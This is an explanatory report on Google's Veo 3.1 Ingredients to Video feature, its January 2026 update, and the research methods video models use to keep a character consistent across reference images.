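# Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video: the January 2026 update to reference images and character consistency

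## What is Ingredients to Video, and how does someone use it?

Veo is a family of AI models that make short videos, with sound, from a written description called a prompt. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops it and describes its purpose on the model's home page, *Veo 3.1*, as "cinematic video with audio". Ingredients to Video is a feature of Veo 3.1, the version that Google released in October 2025. It lets a user add up to three pictures to the prompt, perhaps of a person, a coat and a kitchen, and the model makes a clip with those things in it. Google calls each picture an ingredient, or a reference image in its guides for developers.

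Google updated the feature in January 2026. The announcement, *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video* (Wong, 2026), promised livelier clips from short prompts and characters who look more consistent when the setting changes.

### Reference images and first frames

Veo can also use a picture as the first frame of a video, which is different from Ingredients to Video. One example in Google's developer guide, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, starts from a picture of tiny surfers riding waves in a stone bathroom sink. The video opens on that picture and then animates it, so the sink, the light and the camera position all come from the picture.

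A reference image determines how one thing looks and leaves the rest open. Another example in the guide uses two pictures, an angler fish in dark water and a child's pink princess costume on a plain background. The prompt describes a scene that appears in neither picture, with a silly cartoon version of the fish wearing the costume and waving the wand.

A single request cannot use both a first frame and reference images. Scenario (2026), a platform that offers Veo through its own interface, does not let customers set them together. Vercel, which also offers the model, ignores the reference images if a request contains both (*Veo 3.1*). Someone who wants an exact opening shot therefore has to give up the references for that clip.

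The main reason to use reference images is to keep a character recognisable. Suppose a parent makes a bedtime film about a grandmother with short white hair, round glasses and a green cardigan with one odd brown button. The film has good identity consistency if she keeps the look of the reference image within each clip and from one clip to the next, such as from her kitchen to the bus stop. If her glasses become square when she turns her head, or the brown button is green by the time she reaches the bus stop, that is identity drift. A reference image leaves much less room for drift than words alone, since thousands of faces fit "short white hair and round glasses".

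### Where people find it

Wong listed these products for the January update, along with YouTube's apps for short videos:

- Flow is Google's online studio for making films with its generative models. It began as a filmmaking tool built around Veo, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google Flow just got much better at turning ideas into finished videos*, and now handles image generation and editing too.
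- The Gemini app is Google's general-purpose chatbot.
- Google Vids is a video editor aimed mostly at office work.
- The Gemini API is the interface through which developers' own programs send requests to Google's models.
- Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for companies that build on such models. Google now calls it Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

Veo is no longer the newest Google video model available in most of these places. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reported in November that the newer Omni model makes clips of up to 15 seconds and is available in the Gemini app, Flow and Google Vids.

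### One request, from pictures to clip

The feature is easiest to understand through the Gemini API, because every setting there has a name. Google's main example uses three pictures: a woman with dark hair and brown eyes, a dress of layered pink and fuchsia feathers, and a pair of pink heart-shaped sunglasses. In the prompt, which is about a hundred words long, the woman wears the dress and sunglasses and walks through the shallow turquoise water of a lagoon while the camera pulls back to show the dress's train floating behind her.

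| Part of the request | In the example | What the Gemini API accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | About 100 words | Up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Reference images | Dress, sunglasses, woman | Up to three |
| Reference type | "asset" for each picture | "asset" in all of Google's examples |
| Aspect ratio | Default: 16:9 (landscape) | 16:9 or 9:16 (portrait) |
| Resolution | Default: 720p | 720p, 1080p or 4K |
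| Length | 8 seconds | Only 8 seconds with reference images |

Much of the prompt describes what the pictures already show because, according to Vercel, Veo has no syntax for referring to a particular picture. A user cannot write "put picture one on the person in picture three", and the request has no field for that either. The prompt therefore has to link the woman to the dress by describing a dark-haired woman wearing a feathered dress. The rest of the prompt adds the lagoon, the walk and the camera movement, which no picture shows.

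As of July 2026, the Python version of the example gives an error when run as written. It names one picture `sunglasses_reference` but later refers to it as `glasses_reference`, and it leaves out an import. The JavaScript version has neither mistake.

Sending the request starts a video-generation job on Google's servers and immediately returns an "operation", a reference the program uses to check on the job. The program checks every ten seconds until the status changes to done. Google says the wait ranges from 11 seconds to 6 minutes, with the longest waits at peak hours. Since May 2026, Google's servers can send a notification when a long job ends, so developers can skip the repeated checks.

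The output is one video file with a soundtrack, which the model generates along with the pictures. The Gemini API has no silent option for Veo 3.1. The program then has to download the file within two days, before Google deletes it.

On Google Cloud, a language model may rewrite the user's prompt before the video model receives it. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes how this model adds camera movements, sound effects and other detail, which helps people who write short prompts. Google Cloud returns the rewritten text only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so someone who sent the hundred-word lagoon prompt would not see the changes.

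Google Cloud also lets users make the request without code. According to its guide *Generate videos from references*, the user opens the platform's studio page, picks "Reference-to-video (Subject)" from a menu, uploads one to three pictures, types a prompt and clicks Run. The guide's code sample is simpler than the lagoon one. It uses a single picture, of a vase, and a prompt in which a person carries the vase in and puts it on a kitchen table. The picture determines what the vase looks like, but the model makes up the person and the kitchen, so a second clip from the same request could easily have a different person in a different kitchen.

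The Cloud route is now the safer one to plan around. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent log of changes to Google's documentation, recorded on 30 September 2026 that Google had set 22 October as the shutdown date for the Veo 3.1 preview models in the Gemini API. Google's own changelog did not mention the shutdown as of 13 October, but Google keeps a separate page for shutdown dates. If the date held, the lagoon request no longer works as written. The Gemini API limits given here are those of July 2026. On the Cloud platform, the standard model will be retired no earlier than 4 May 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1*.

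### The limits in practice

A video can use at most three reference images on any platform. On Google Cloud, each must be a JPEG or PNG file no larger than 20 MB. The cheaper Veo 3.1 Lite doesn't accept reference images in the Gemini API.

A clip made from reference images always lasts 8 seconds. Veo 3.1 can also make 4- or 6-second clips from text alone. Google Cloud's studio page lists those lengths for reference images too, but its model specifications allow only 8 seconds. Eight seconds is enough for one action and about twenty words of speech at an ordinary pace. To get a two-second reaction shot, the user generates the full clip and cuts six seconds.

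The video runs at 24 frames a second, the usual rate for cinema, so each clip has 192 still images, and the character has to look right in all of them. Phone footage often runs at 30 or 60 frames a second, so when someone mixes it with Veo clips, the editing program has to convert one to match the other.

Each Gemini API request returns one video, while a Google Cloud request can return up to four. Clips from the same prompt differ, so people often want several to choose from. Gemini API users get them by sending the request again.

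The last limit concerns the seed, a number that sets the starting point for the random part of generation. With many image models, the same seed and prompt produce the same picture, but Google's documents differ on how far this holds for Veo. Google Cloud describes the seed as a way to reproduce videos if nothing else in the request changes. According to the Gemini API guide, however, the seed "doesn't guarantee determinism, but slightly improves it". It is safer to rely on the Gemini description, which means that a clip in which the grandmother looks exactly right may be impossible to make again. Because clips are deleted after two days, the only way to be sure of keeping one is to download it before then.

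### Asset references and style references

Each picture in the lagoon request is labelled "asset", which means it shows a person or thing that should keep its appearance. A style image supplies only a visual style, such as its colours, its lighting or the look of folded paper. The documents contradict each other on whether Veo 3.1 accepts style images.

The distinction between asset and style images goes back to Veo 2. According to Google Cloud's *Use reference images to guide video generation*, from August 2025, an experimental version of that model accepted either up to three asset images or a single style image. Two months later, Google's *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* still mentioned "applying a specific style" as a use for reference images. The settings table in the Gemini API guide also refers to "style and content references", and Scenario gives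 its customers an explicit switch between ASSET and STYLE.

Every working example is evidence against this. All of the reference-image code in the Gemini API guide uses "asset", and so does all of the Veo code in the current Google Cloud guide, which now calls the pictures "subject images" and no longer mentions style in the description. Scenario's list is also weak evidence. The company generates it automatically from its own configuration files, and in April 2026 the list still ruled out portrait video with reference images, three months after Google had added it.

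Veo 3.1 most likely takes only asset images, and the mentions of style are probably left over from Veo 2 or meant loosely. Users can still get a particular style by describing it in words, as with the cartoon fish, or by drawing the references in that style. Wong includes textures and stylised backgrounds among the things a user can combine, and a watercolour street can be used as an asset like any other place.

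### Filling the three places

It is easy to use up all three pictures. A scene with two characters in a particular room needs one picture for each character and one for the room, which leaves none for the letter that one of them is holding. In the lagoon example, the woman, her dress and her sunglasses each have a picture, so the prompt has to describe the lagoon in words.

A user can apparently supply images of three different things, or three views of one face, which ought to help when the character turns away from the camera. Google's Gemini API guide and Cloud guide both describe up to three images "of a single person, character, or product", which suggests that every image must show the same subject. But the lagoon example and the fish in its costume both use images of different subjects.

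A user can use fewer reference images by combining subjects before the video stage. If an image model first makes a picture of the woman already wearing the dress and sunglasses, she needs one reference image instead of three, which leaves room for a picture of the lagoon. The combined picture loses some detail, since the sunglasses fill only a small part of it. It makes sense to use reference images for whatever viewers will see again. A room that the story returns to five times probably needs one, or its furniture will change between visits, but the prompt can describe a room that appears in only one clip.

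### The same pictures across a longer story

A one-minute film needs eight 8-second clips, each made with a separate request. A reference-image request doesn't refer to any earlier clip, so the user has to rely on the images to keep the character consistent. The user sends the same picture of the grandmother each time and changes the prompt: she fills the kettle, she looks for her keys, she waits for the bus. The other two reference images can change with the scene, such as from the kitchen to the street. Wong describes this use, in which one character appears in several scenes, and objects, backgrounds or textures reappear as needed.

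*A spooky day in the life*, an October 2025 walkthrough on Google Cloud's forum, shows the whole process through a story about dog costumes. The author made separate pictures with Nano Banana, Google's image model, and used Veo to generate clips from them. The author then added narration, generated music with Lyria, Google's music model, and used the free program FFmpeg to cut and join everything. According to the author, using separate pictures gave control over the character, costume and background. Most of the work happens outside Veo, which generates the shots but leaves the editing to the user.

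Users can also get past 8 seconds by extending a finished clip. Each extension adds 7 seconds, and users can do this up to 20 times, for a total of 148 seconds at 720p. This suits a single unbroken scene. But the model continues from the last second of the clip, and the request in Google's example contains only the earlier video and a new prompt, with no reference images. For a story that moves between places, generating new clips from the same reference images works better.

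Users can supply photographs of a real product or a real adult, but an invented character has to be drawn or generated. Wong suggests making the pictures with Nano Banana Pro, the more powerful version of the image model, which is available in the Gemini app and in Flow. The announcement doesn't explain why, but several reasons are plausible. A still image is quicker to correct than a video, so the user can settle the grandmother's face and the brown button before making any clips. An image model can also put a costume on a plain background, as in the fish example, so that fewer unwanted details could end up in the video. It can also show the same character from the side or in another coat.

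The Pro version is suggested but not required. Google's Veo examples use other versions of Nano Banana, and in October 2026 Google released Nano Banana 2.1, which it says keeps characters more consistent over a series of edits.

### Rules on people, and checks on the video

In most regions, the Gemini API lets a text prompt generate people of any age, but a request with reference images must use the "allow_adult" setting, which permits adults but not children. In the European Union, Britain, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, text prompts must use that setting too. On Google Cloud, it is the default for requests with reference images, and the only alternative is to allow no people at all.

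The setting has not always worked as Google describes it. *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation*, a post on Google's developer forum from the summer of 2026, reports that the Gemini API rejected "allow_adult" as unsupported for a project in Sweden, although the guide gives it as the only valid value there. This is a single report about a new account, and the account itself may be the cause. It is still a reason to try a short test before planning a film around human characters.

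Google automatically runs safety filters on every user's prompts and uploaded photos, and blocks prompts that break its terms. It also filters the finished video and checks it for memorised content, meaning footage that copies the model's training data too closely. Google gives privacy, copyright and bias as the reasons for these checks, but does not say how similar footage must be to count as memorised. The soundtrack alone can cause a video to be blocked, either because a filter flags it or because the audio processing fails. Google does not charge for blocked videos.

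A video that passes carries SynthID, an invisible digital watermark that Google's tools embed in what they produce. In December 2025 Google extended the Gemini app's watermark checker from images to video, so anyone can now upload a clip and ask whether Google AI made it. The check covers only Google's tools, so a clip may still come from another company's model if the app finds no watermark.

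## What did Google change between October 2025 and January 2026?

Ingredients to Video started in Flow, which Google launched in May 2025, according to ETCentric's *Google Veo 3.1 Advances Generative Video in Flow and Vertex* (2025). In October, Google added sound to the feature and offered it to developers, and in November it brought the feature to the Gemini app. The January update added vertical output and 4K, which anyone can confirm in Google's documentation. Google also said the clips had improved, but only tests can show whether that is true.

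### The October release

Flow was five months old when Google released Veo 3.1 on 15 October 2025, and people had made more than 275 million videos with it. They could combine reference images with Ingredients to Video, but the resulting clips had no sound. Gallegos and Iljic (2025) announced in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* that Google was adding sound to this tool, to Frames to Video, which generates the movement between a first and a last picture, and to Extend, which continues a finished clip. A user who wanted the grandmother to ask about her keys no longer had to make her voice in another program and match it to her lips.

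The October release also brought reference images to the Gemini API. In the API's changelog for that day, Google listed the use of up to three images as a new feature of Veo 3.1. Veo 3.1 cost the same as Veo 3.

Google's posts from that day conflict on whether the feature was ready. Gallegos and Iljic wrote in a footnote that it was still coming to the Gemini API, while Google offered it to developers with sample code. In *Veo 3.1 Reference Images*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that the API rejected every request containing a reference image, even though the code came from Google's guide.

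The aspect ratio may partly explain the failures. The request in the post asked for a 9:16 video, but Google's *在 Gemini API 中使用 Veo 3.1 生成视频*, an older Chinese version of the API guide, allows only 16:9 with reference images, so that request would have failed anyway. However, the developer wrote that every such request failed, and the aspect ratio explains this only if they were all for vertical videos.

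In its October developer post, Google already said that Veo 3.1 kept characters consistent across several scenes, and it recommended using reference images for this. PetaPixel's *Google Veo 3.1 Lets You Combine Different Photos into Seamless AI Video* (2025) described how the model could put a character, a location and an object into one scene with sound. The January claims are therefore about doing these things better.

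### The Gemini app and Google Vids

The Gemini app got the feature on 14 November 2025. The app's official account announced it that day for phones and computers in a post on X, which the news site LatestLY quotes. Users needed a paid plan (Google AI Plus, Pro or Ultra), according to Android Central's *Google is making it easier for Gemini app users to generate videos*. The Decoder's *Google Gemini now lets users guide AI video with multiple reference images* noted that Flow still allowed slightly more videos than the app and could also join scenes together.

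The feature's arrival date in Google Vids is less clear. Google announced it on 18 November in *Use “Ingredients to Video” from Veo 3.1 to create clips from images* (2025). But Google's *Ingredients to Video in Veo 3.1 now supports portrait-sized clips* (2026), from 13 January, says it arrived "last month", which would be December.

Both months could be right. According to Tax Heal's *Bring Static Images to Life*, Google began the rollout on 12 November with organisations that had opted to receive new features early, and scheduled the full release to start on 3 December. A tax website is a weak source for Google's release dates, but these dates would explain why Google gave two different months. Most customers probably got the feature in December.

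Google made its boldest consistency claim of the period in the November announcement for Vids. It suggested uploading a picture of a character to make a multi-shot story in which the face "remains identical, even with changing expressions and camera angles". The January update could not have improved on this if it had been literally true in November.

### The January announcement, claim by claim

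The table compares the options Google offered and the quality claims it made in October 2025 with those in January 2026. Options are things a user can select, and quality claims are about how good the resulting video is.

| Subject | October release | January update | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Videos follow prompts more closely | Livelier clips even from short prompts | Quality claim |
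| Dialogue | Richer sound, including natural conversations | Richer dialogue and storytelling | Quality claim |
| Characters | Consistent across several scenes | More consistent, even when the setting changes | Quality claim |
| Objects and backgrounds | Reference images can show an object or a scene | More consistent, and reusable across scenes | Quality claim |
| Blending | Characters, objects and styles in one scene | Smoother mix of characters, objects, textures and stylised backgrounds | Quality claim |
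| Shape, with reference images | 16:9 only | 16:9 or 9:16 | New option |
| Resolution | 720p or 1080p | 720p, sharper 1080p or 4K | New option (4K) and quality claim (1080p) |

Wong gave no measurements for the quality claims. Testing them would require something like a human preference test, in which people choose the better of two systems' videos for the same input.

**Livelier clips.** A short prompt leaves most of the action and camera movement to the model, so the result can easily be a clip of someone standing still. Google's January post about Vids says the update brings a faster pace and more engaging shots. On Google Cloud, a change to the prompt rewriter could also make clips livelier without any change to the video model, but Google's January posts do not mention the rewriter.

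Wong doesn't explain whether "richer" dialogue means more lines, better lines or more natural delivery. More lines would not help much in an 8-second clip. Better lines would matter mainly to people who let the model write the dialogue. If the prompt already contains the grandmother's exact words, only the delivery can improve.

**More consistent characters.** Wong called identity consistency "better than ever". *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, 2026), the announcement for developers, described characters and settings that stay consistent "across videos". Google's Logan Kilpatrick also listed better consistency with reference images, in a post that TestingCatalog quotes. These statements are mostly about keeping a character the same between clips or scenes, and less about drift within a single clip, so a test should measure the two separately.

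**More consistent objects and backgrounds.** This claim matters most for stories that return to the same place. If the grandmother's kettle is on the left of the stove in the first scene, it should still be there in the fifth. In October, users could already reuse a picture of an object or background across scenes, so the improvement may be in how closely the model follows the picture each time.

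**Better blending.** Separate pictures usually differ in lighting, scale and style, so a bad blend looks like a collage. Google's AI account on X promoted the update with a clip made from three photos, in a post reproduced by the Japanese technology site PC Watch. Companies pick their best examples for such posts, so one clip can show that the blend sometimes works but not how often.

### Expressive videos and expressive faces

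Some coverage of the update suggested that Google had promised more expressive faces. TechCrunch mentioned better character expressions, and the subtitle of Mishra's *Google Veo 3.1 Update Brings Easy Vertical AI Video Creation* listed "Character Motion, Expressions" among the improvements.

In the announcement, Wong uses "expressive" only for Veo and its videos, and connects the word with dialogue, storytelling and a feeling of life. Google DeepMind promised "more expressive and dynamic clips" in a post on X that day, which TestingCatalog also quotes. Neither the announcement nor the X post mentions faces, and neither does Fortin's post or the one about Vids.

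Livelier clips may well include livelier faces, but they don't have to. A clip could have quick camera moves and a chatty grandmother whose face barely changes, or the camera could stay still while she slowly begins to smile. A test that found more movement in the January clips would support Google's claim but wouldn't settle the one about faces.

### What native vertical output changes

In October, Veo 3.1 could already make vertical video, the usual format for watching on a phone, from text alone or from a first frame, as BGR's *Google Launches New Veo 3.1 AI Video Model And Improved Editing Capabilities* reported. Only videos made with reference images had to be horizontal.

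A user who wanted a vertical clip of the grandmother therefore had to either make a vertical still of her with an image model and use it as the first frame instead of the reference images, or generate a horizontal clip with the reference images and crop it.

Cropping loses most of the picture. A 720p horizontal frame is 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. A 9:16 crop that keeps the full height has a width of

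720 × 9/16 = 405 pixels.

That is 405 of the 1280 columns, or about 32% of the picture. The share is the same at any resolution because it depends only on the two aspect ratios.

The crop is also small, so an editing program has to enlarge it about 1.8 times in each direction to fill a vertical frame of 720 by 1280 pixels. This spreads roughly 292,000 original pixels over 922,000. Cropping a 1080p clip gives a sharper result but still loses 68% of the scene.

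The bigger problem is often what the crop removes. Suppose the grandmother stands a third of the way in from the left and the bus stops a third of the way in from the right, a common arrangement for a wide shot. Their centres are about 427 pixels apart, so a 405-pixel crop cannot include both. A crop from the middle of the frame cuts each of them roughly in half. The editor can move the crop to follow her, but then most of the bus is missing.

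With native vertical output, the model generates the whole scene in a vertical frame from the start. It can put the grandmother near the camera and the bus behind her, higher in the frame. Android Authority says this keeps subjects centred and arranges movement vertically. Fortin also contrasts full-frame vertical video with cropping from landscape.

The documentation confirms the vertical option. The older API guide restricts reference images to 16:9, and Google's later guide has no such restriction. The documentation doesn't show whether the model composes well for a tall frame.

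Fortin also wrote that vertical mode delivers faster results, but gave no times. Both versions of the guide give the same range for the wait, and it is wide enough that a modest speedup could fall within it. Part of the time saved may come from not having to crop the clip afterwards.

### Which products got the changes

The January update reached six groups of users. Wong listed the improved Ingredients to Video and vertical output for every product, but 1080p and 4K upscaling only for Flow and the two developer platforms.

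| Product | First had Ingredients to Video | Vertical output in January | Upscaling to 1080p and 4K in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 2025, before the October release | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini API | 15 October 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Vertex AI | 15 October 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini app | 14 November 2025 | Yes | No |
| Google Vids | Announced 18 November 2025 | Yes | No |
| YouTube Shorts and YouTube Create | 13 January 2026 | Yes | No |

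YouTube was the only service to get Ingredients to Video for the first time in the January update. YouTube's products include Shorts, for short vertical videos, and YouTube Create, an editing app. From 13 January, people making Shorts could combine three images into one clip, according to PPC Land.

The change in Vids mainly helped companies that post on social media. Google suggested making clips from pictures of a company's office, products and employees. Administrators could not turn the feature off separately.

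The dates in the last two columns are approximate. Wong wrote that the Gemini app had the update "starting today", but that it was still "rolling out" to Flow, Vids, the Gemini API and Vertex AI. A clip made in Flow on 14 January could therefore be from before or after the update.

### What the technical record shows

Google's changelog for the Gemini API has only one line about the January update. It lists 4K output for Veo and more support for portrait video in all resolutions, but includes nothing about reference images, more consistent characters, dialogue or livelier movement.

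The changelog does sometimes include quality improvements. Google used it in December 2025 to announce more expressive speech models with better pacing, and in October 2026 Google listed better character consistency among the improvements in Nano Banana 2.1. Still, the lack of a similar line for this update is only weak evidence that nothing else changed. Fortin's post from the same day refers to an "updated model" that preserves characters and backgrounds, and the changelog's writer may have left that out.

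The update dates in the API guide are another clue. The guide's older version lists September 2025 as the latest update to `veo-3.1-generate-preview`, the main Veo 3.1 model in the Gemini API. The later version lists January 2026 under the same model name. Veo 3.1 Fast, which is cheaper and faster, has the same two dates.

The guide doesn't explain what counts as an update, so the January date could reflect either a new model or new output options for the old one. It can't be the date of public release, because the September date is a month before Veo 3.1 came out.

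Vertex AI uses different names and dates. In June 2026 Google Cloud still listed a preview version released on 15 October 2025, although it had scheduled that version for removal on 2 April. It told customers to move to `veo-3.1-generate-001`, released on 17 November 2025. Google Cloud lists no January version of the standard model.

The November version now offers 4K output, which Google announced in January, so Google Cloud apparently added the option without changing the version's name or release date. Google could have improved quality the same way, but there is no way to tell from the dates.

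### Why it is hard to compare before and after

The simplest test of what changed would be to send the same pictures and prompts to the October and January versions. Developers could not do this through the Gemini API after the update, because both versions were named `veo-3.1-generate-preview`. A request for that name went to whichever version Google was running at the time, and developers could not request the earlier one.

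Vertex AI had two model names, at least until the planned removal in April, but neither dates from January. If the November version kept the grandmother's face more consistent than the October preview, the improvement might have come in November, in January or in between.

The remaining option is to compare new clips with old ones. A tester needs clips made before 13 January, with the exact prompt, pictures and settings for each. The new clips should use 16:9 and 720p, which were available before and after the update, so that differences in shape or sharpness do not affect the result. Old clips from the Gemini API are still available only if someone downloaded them within two days.

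The tester also needs many of them, because clips from the same request differ. If the grandmother's glasses stay round in seven of ten old clips and nine of ten new ones, the difference could easily be luck. If they stay round in 70 of 100 old clips and 90 of 100 new ones, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Few people who used the feature in October are likely to have saved 100 clips of the same scene.

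## How can a video model keep a character looking the same?

Google has described Veo's general design but has not published how Veo 3.1 uses reference images. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* explains the model in one paragraph, which describes latent diffusion, a standard technique, and doesn't mention reference images. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) lists images among the inputs and names "complete consistency throughout complex scenes" as a remaining challenge. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) refers readers to that card for the design of the newer Lite model.

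Other laboratories have published much more, and the methods described from here on come from their research systems. Veo may work differently, but these systems also make a clip from a prompt and a few pictures, so they are the best available guide to what can go wrong and why.

### From noise to a clip

An 8-second clip at 720p has 192 frames of 1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel. That makes about 531 million numbers, far too many to process efficiently, so a network called an autoencoder compresses the video into a much smaller set of numbers, called latents, and can turn them back into pixels. Veo 3 compresses both sound and pictures this way.

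During training, the system mixes the latents of a real clip with random noise, and a second network learns to remove the noise. To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and applies this network repeatedly, guided by the prompt. The autoencoder then turns the cleaned latents into video.

Google doesn't give its training objective. A common one is rectified flow, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used in *Phantom*, a system from ByteDance that accepts one to four reference images. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

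xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

uₜ = ε − x₀

Loss = ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − uₜ ‖²

- x₀ is the latents of a real training clip.
- ε is random noise of the same size, drawn from a normal distribution.
- t is the noise level, chosen at random between 0 (clean) and 1 (pure noise).
- xₜ is the noisy mixture that the network receives.
- uₜ is the velocity, meaning the change in the mixture per unit of added noise.
- c is the guidance, in this case the prompt and the reference images.
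- v is the network's estimate of the velocity.
- The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the estimate and the true velocity.

Phantom takes 50 small steps and makes a new estimate at each one, because a single estimate from pure noise would produce a blur. Pure noise fits many different clips, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is their average. One subtraction would recover the clip only if the estimate were perfect, because then xₜ − t uₜ = x₀.

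A reference image helps by narrowing the range of clips that the network has to average over.

The denoising network in both Veo 3 and Phantom is a transformer. A transformer divides the latents into tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture over a short time. An operation called attention gives each token information from other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. Attention lets the grandmother's face late in the clip match her face at the start, and it can also match her face to one in a reference image.

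### Feeding in the reference images

The most direct method is to turn each reference image into tokens and place them beside the video's own tokens. Phantom compresses the pictures with an autoencoder and attaches the result to the noisy video latents. To save computation, it limits attention to small windows of the video, so it adds the reference tokens to every window to let each part of the clip attend directly to the grandmother's picture. The training loss ignores the reference tokens because the network only has to produce the video.

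Phantom also passes each picture through CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP captures what a picture shows, such as an elderly woman in a cardigan, but loses fine detail. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a score for similarity to the reference fell from 0.523 to 0.302 without the autoencoder features. Without CLIP, it fell only to 0.519, but faces had more artifacts. The brown button on the cardigan would depend mostly on the autoencoder.

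*MAGREF* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) places all the reference images on one blank canvas and compresses the canvas. It then stacks the result on the noisy video latents instead of placing it beside them. If each position in the video latents holds C numbers, the network receives 2C + 4 numbers per position: C for the noisy video, C for the canvas, and four for a mask that marks where each subject is. Training shuffles the subjects around the canvas so that the network can't rely on, say, people always being on the left.

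Deng and colleagues argued that extra tokens disturb the labels a transformer uses to place each token in space and time. Later work supports this, but also shows that the token method can be repaired. *MV-S2V* (2026) compared three ways of labelling reference tokens and found that giving them time positions separate from the video's produced the best consistency. The other two deformed objects and caused sudden changes. *MSR* (2026) describes an early version that joined the reference images together like a short film, although neighbouring "frames" could show unrelated subjects. The final version encodes each image separately.

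A third method uses a face encoder such as ArcFace, a face-recognition network. The encoder turns a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that stays similar across photographs of the same person. This helps keep the face consistent but not the clothes, and many of these systems handle only one person.

Whichever method a system uses, it also needs to balance the pictures against the prompt. Phantom makes three predictions at each step: one without guidance, one with the images only, and one with the images and the text. It combines them like this:

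x = x_none + w₁ (x_image − x_none) + w₂ (x_both − x_image)

The first bracket is the change the images make, and w₁ is its strength. The second is the further change the text makes, with strength w₂. Phantom sets w₁ to 3 and w₂ to 7.5. Suppose the three predictions for one number in the latents are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.55. The result is 0.50 + 3 × 0.04 + 7.5 × 0.01 = 0.695, well above all three. Exaggerating the changes makes the clip follow the images and text more closely, but it takes three predictions per step, or 150 for 50 steps.

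### Why a face drifts

Identity drift happens partly because faces take up little of the frame. The loss above counts every part of the frame equally, so if the grandmother's face fills 2% of it, it accounts for about 2% of the training signal. The network can still score well if it gets the kitchen and the cardigan right but her nose slightly wrong.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vera*, changed the loss to count faces more:

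Loss = Σ W (v − u)² / Σ W

Here v and u are the estimated and true velocities, as before, and W is a map with higher weights inside faces than outside them. The sums run over every position in the latents. The description of the method doesn't include the weights, but if each position inside a face had ten times the weight of one outside, a face that fills 2% of the frame would have 20/(20 + 98), or about 17%, of the total weight.

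Vera also changes how attention works inside the transformer. Attention normally runs in both directions, so while the video tokens get information from the reference, the reference tokens also pick up poses and background from the noisy video. Vera prevents this by blocking the second direction in the early layers. In the middle layers, where the video tokens take in most of the identity information, it strengthens the information they get from the reference.

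In Xu and colleagues' tests, Vera scored 0.571 for face similarity, against 0.531 for the larger version of VACE, an open system from 2025, and 0.495 for the larger version of Phantom. Vera is also smaller, with 5 billion parameters to their 14 billion. However, its motion was less smooth than that of either system.

Movement also causes drift. *FaithfulFaces* (2026) reports that in clips from both open and commercial systems, faces became distorted as the subject moved, for instance during a boxing routine. It addresses this by giving the model extra information about how a face looks in different poses.

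Sometimes the model lacks the information it needs to keep a character consistent. A picture of the grandmother from the front doesn't show her profile, so the model has to invent it. *MV-S2V* found that consistency tended to improve with the number of views of a subject. A first frame can give the model even less information than a reference image. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clip that opens on a person's back. The model never sees the face, so it may generate a different one when the person turns around. This is a drawback of making a still image first and then animating it.

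### Mixing up two characters

When a scene has two people, the model has to match each reference image with the right words in the prompt and the right moving figure. If it fails, one person may get the other's glasses, or both may end up with the same face.

Vague prompts make a model more likely to confuse the people in its reference images. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Phantom made this mistake with a prompt about a family of three having a meal. It got the people right after the prompt was rewritten to identify each one by age and clothes, such as an elderly man in a suit. Phantom's training captions describe each subject distinctly, and a language model rewrites users' prompts to match. Together these changes raised the success rate with several subjects from 65% to 95%.

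The same advice probably applies to Veo, since a Veo prompt can't refer to a picture by number. "The white-haired woman in the green cardigan" and "the tall woman in the red coat" give the model details to match with each picture, unlike "two women talking."

### Pasting the picture into the clip

In the opposite failure, which researchers call "copy-paste", the clip keeps too much of the reference image. The grandmother has the right face, but also the same pose, the same lighting and perhaps the same wall behind her, whatever the prompt asks for. Liu and colleagues show a girl whose expression never changes, although the prompt asks for it to change.

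When a video model copies the pose, lighting and background of a reference image along with the character, the cause is usually its training data. The easiest way to get a reference image for a training clip is to take a frame from that clip. The frame's pose, lighting and background then match the video, so copying them lowers the loss and the model learns to do it.

If the reference comes from a different video of the same person, copying its pose or lighting raises the training loss, because they don't match the target clip. Only features that both videos share, such as the shape of the face, still help.

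Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Phantom-Data*. They searched 53 million video clips and 3 billion images for different pictures of the same subject. They rejected matches that were too similar, which were probably near-copies, and matches that were too different, which probably showed someone else. For people and animals, they accepted only pictures from other parts of the same long video. This left about a million pairs. They then trained a small version of Phantom on four kinds of data.

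| Source of the reference images | Similarity to reference (DINO) | Consistency rated by GPT-4o | Prompt following | Viewers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clip | 0.478 | 2.48 | 2.07 | 6% |
| Same clip, with altered pictures | 0.473 | 2.79 | 2.43 | 11% |
| Other clips, faces only | 0.354 | 2.38 | 3.02 | 7% |
| Other clips, all kinds of subject | 0.416 | 3.04 | 3.83 | 76% |

The votes came from six people who each chose the best of four videos in 50 cases. Altering the pictures, such as by removing the background or changing the colours, helped only a little because it can't show the subject from a new angle.

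Chen and colleagues say the new method keeps identity as consistent as training on the same clip does, but the results in the table are mixed. The new method scored 13% lower on DINO, which compares image features, and higher when rated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Pasting may partly explain why training on the same clip scored higher on DINO, since a copied pose makes a frame look more like the reference. The new method's improvement in prompt following is much larger and harder to explain away.

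Data may not be the only cause. According to *Aura* (2026), systems that simply join reference features to the video's features tend to copy too much from the reference images, even when they preserve identity well.

### Expressive faces and stable identity

The easiest way for a network to keep a face recognisable is to hold the expression from the reference image. A smile changes the shape of the mouth, cheeks and eyes, which can make the person harder to recognise.

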